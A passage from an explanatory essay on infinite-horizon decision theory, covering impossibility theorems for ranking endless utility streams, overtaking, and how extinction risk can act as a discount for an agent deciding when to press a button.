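No rule meets all three conditions. Diamond published a proof, which he credited to Menahem Yaari. The button example gives an easy proof if we count two histories as close when they agree up to some late step. Consider the histories in which the only press comes at step n. Equal treatment requires them all to have the same value. As n grows, they agree with the history in which nobody presses for more and more steps, so continuity requires their shared value to equal the value of never pressing. But monotonicity requires pressing once to have a higher value than never pressing, which is a contradiction.

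Discounting violates equal treatment, the average reward per step violates monotonicity because a single press doesn't change the average, and the original button goal violates continuity.

Giving up continuity isn't enough if every good step has to count. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, prove that no rule can give every endless history a number while meeting just the first two requirements. Suppose that each step is either good or bad, and that such a rule exists. We can then derive a contradiction:

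1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let H(r) be the history in which step n is good exactly when the nth fraction is below r.
2. Make the first bad step of H(r) good, and call the result H⁺(r). By monotonicity, H⁺(r) has a higher value than H(r). There is therefore a gap between the two values, and some fraction lies in it.
3. Take any real number s between r and 1. All the good steps of H(r) are also good in H(s), and so are infinitely many others. If the step we added to H⁺(r) is bad in H(s), exchange it with one of those others, which by equal treatment doesn't change the value. H(s) is then at least as good at every step and better at some, so it has a higher value than H⁺(r).
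4. The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. So every real number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, with its own fraction inside it. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

Overtaking, which compares running totals, avoids the theorem because it ranks histories without assigning them numbers. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2007) proves that no assignment of numbers can reproduce this ranking. Overtaking also leaves some pairs of histories unranked. If one history is good at steps 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and another at steps 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and so on, the lead alternates between them forever.

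An agent that maximises expected utility must assign a number to each history. If its goal counts every good step and weights all dates equally, no utility function can express that goal, whether or not the agent trusts its successors. For goals of this kind, the sceptic is right that infinity causes the problem. In the original button problem, a second press adds nothing, so the theorem doesn't apply and a utility function can express the goal.

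### The risk of extinction as a discount

Sidgwick's exception for uncertainty suggests a way to discount without caring less about later people. If a civilisation has a constant chance h of dying out after each step, that risk acts like a discount factor of γ = 1 − h, as the risk of stopping did for the agents with reflective oracles. Future benefits then count for less only because they may never happen.

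Ramsey excluded such risks by assuming that no misfortune would ever sweep away what people had saved. He later called the possibility of wars and earthquakes the most serious factor he had neglected.

Ramsey also argued that if people discount, they must use a constant rate, because otherwise successive generations would disagree about how to weigh the same two dates. A risk of extinction can change over time without causing this disagreement. If everyone expects the next century to be dangerous and the following one to be safer, people who survive the first will still agree with their ancestors about the risks that remain. Ethics therefore doesn't require the risk to be constant, and whether it is constant is an empirical question. The table shows three possibilities.

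| Risk of extinction after step t | Chance of lasting forever | Expected number of steps | Share of value lost by one more delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0 | 100 | Always 1% |
| 1/(t+2) | 0 | Infinite | Shrinks to zero |
| 1/(t+2)² | 1/2 | Infinite | Shrinks to zero |

Only the first row gives the kind of discounting that Fallenstein and Soares need to compare discounted sums. In the second row, extinction is certain eventually, but the chances of reaching steps 0, 1, 2, ... are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., which have no finite sum. In the third row, the risks themselves have a finite sum, so the civilisation may last forever.

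An agent that compares values exactly and has correct expectations still presses at once in all three cases, because every delay carries some risk. But an agent that tolerates small losses may wait. Suppose it ignores any loss below 0.1%, and the button first becomes available at step 30. In the third row, each delay from then on loses less than 0.1%, so the agent may never press. The civilisation then has about a 97% chance of lasting forever with the button unpressed. In the second row, the agent may likewise keep waiting from step 999 onwards, but the civilisation eventually dies out.

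Even a constant risk may not be enough if the agent doesn't know how large it is. Suppose the agent starts by giving equal probability to a risk of 1% per step and to no risk. Each step that the civilisation survives is evidence that there is no risk. After 219 safe steps, the agent puts the risk of the next delay below 0.1%, so an agent with the same tolerance may begin to wait. The expected number of steps is also infinite from the start, and would be even if the agent gave the risk-free world only one chance in a million.

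To use extinction risk as a discount, a designer has to be certain that the risk will never fall below some fixed level above zero. This is a claim about physics and about how safe a civilisation can make itself, so people who share all their values can still disagree about it. The assumption is also awkward for an agent whose job is to prevent disasters, because the discount weakens as the agent gets better at its job.

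Even if the risk might vanish, the sceptic can still say that an endless future is unlikely. The strength of this reply depends on the goal. In the original button problem, no outcome is worth more than 1, so if an agent makes mistakes only in an endless world, and that world has a one-in-a-million chance, the mistakes lower its expected utility by at most a millionth. But if the goal adds up good steps and weights them equally, an endless world with the same probability can contribute an infinite amount to the expected total, so the agent can't ignore it just because it is unlikely.
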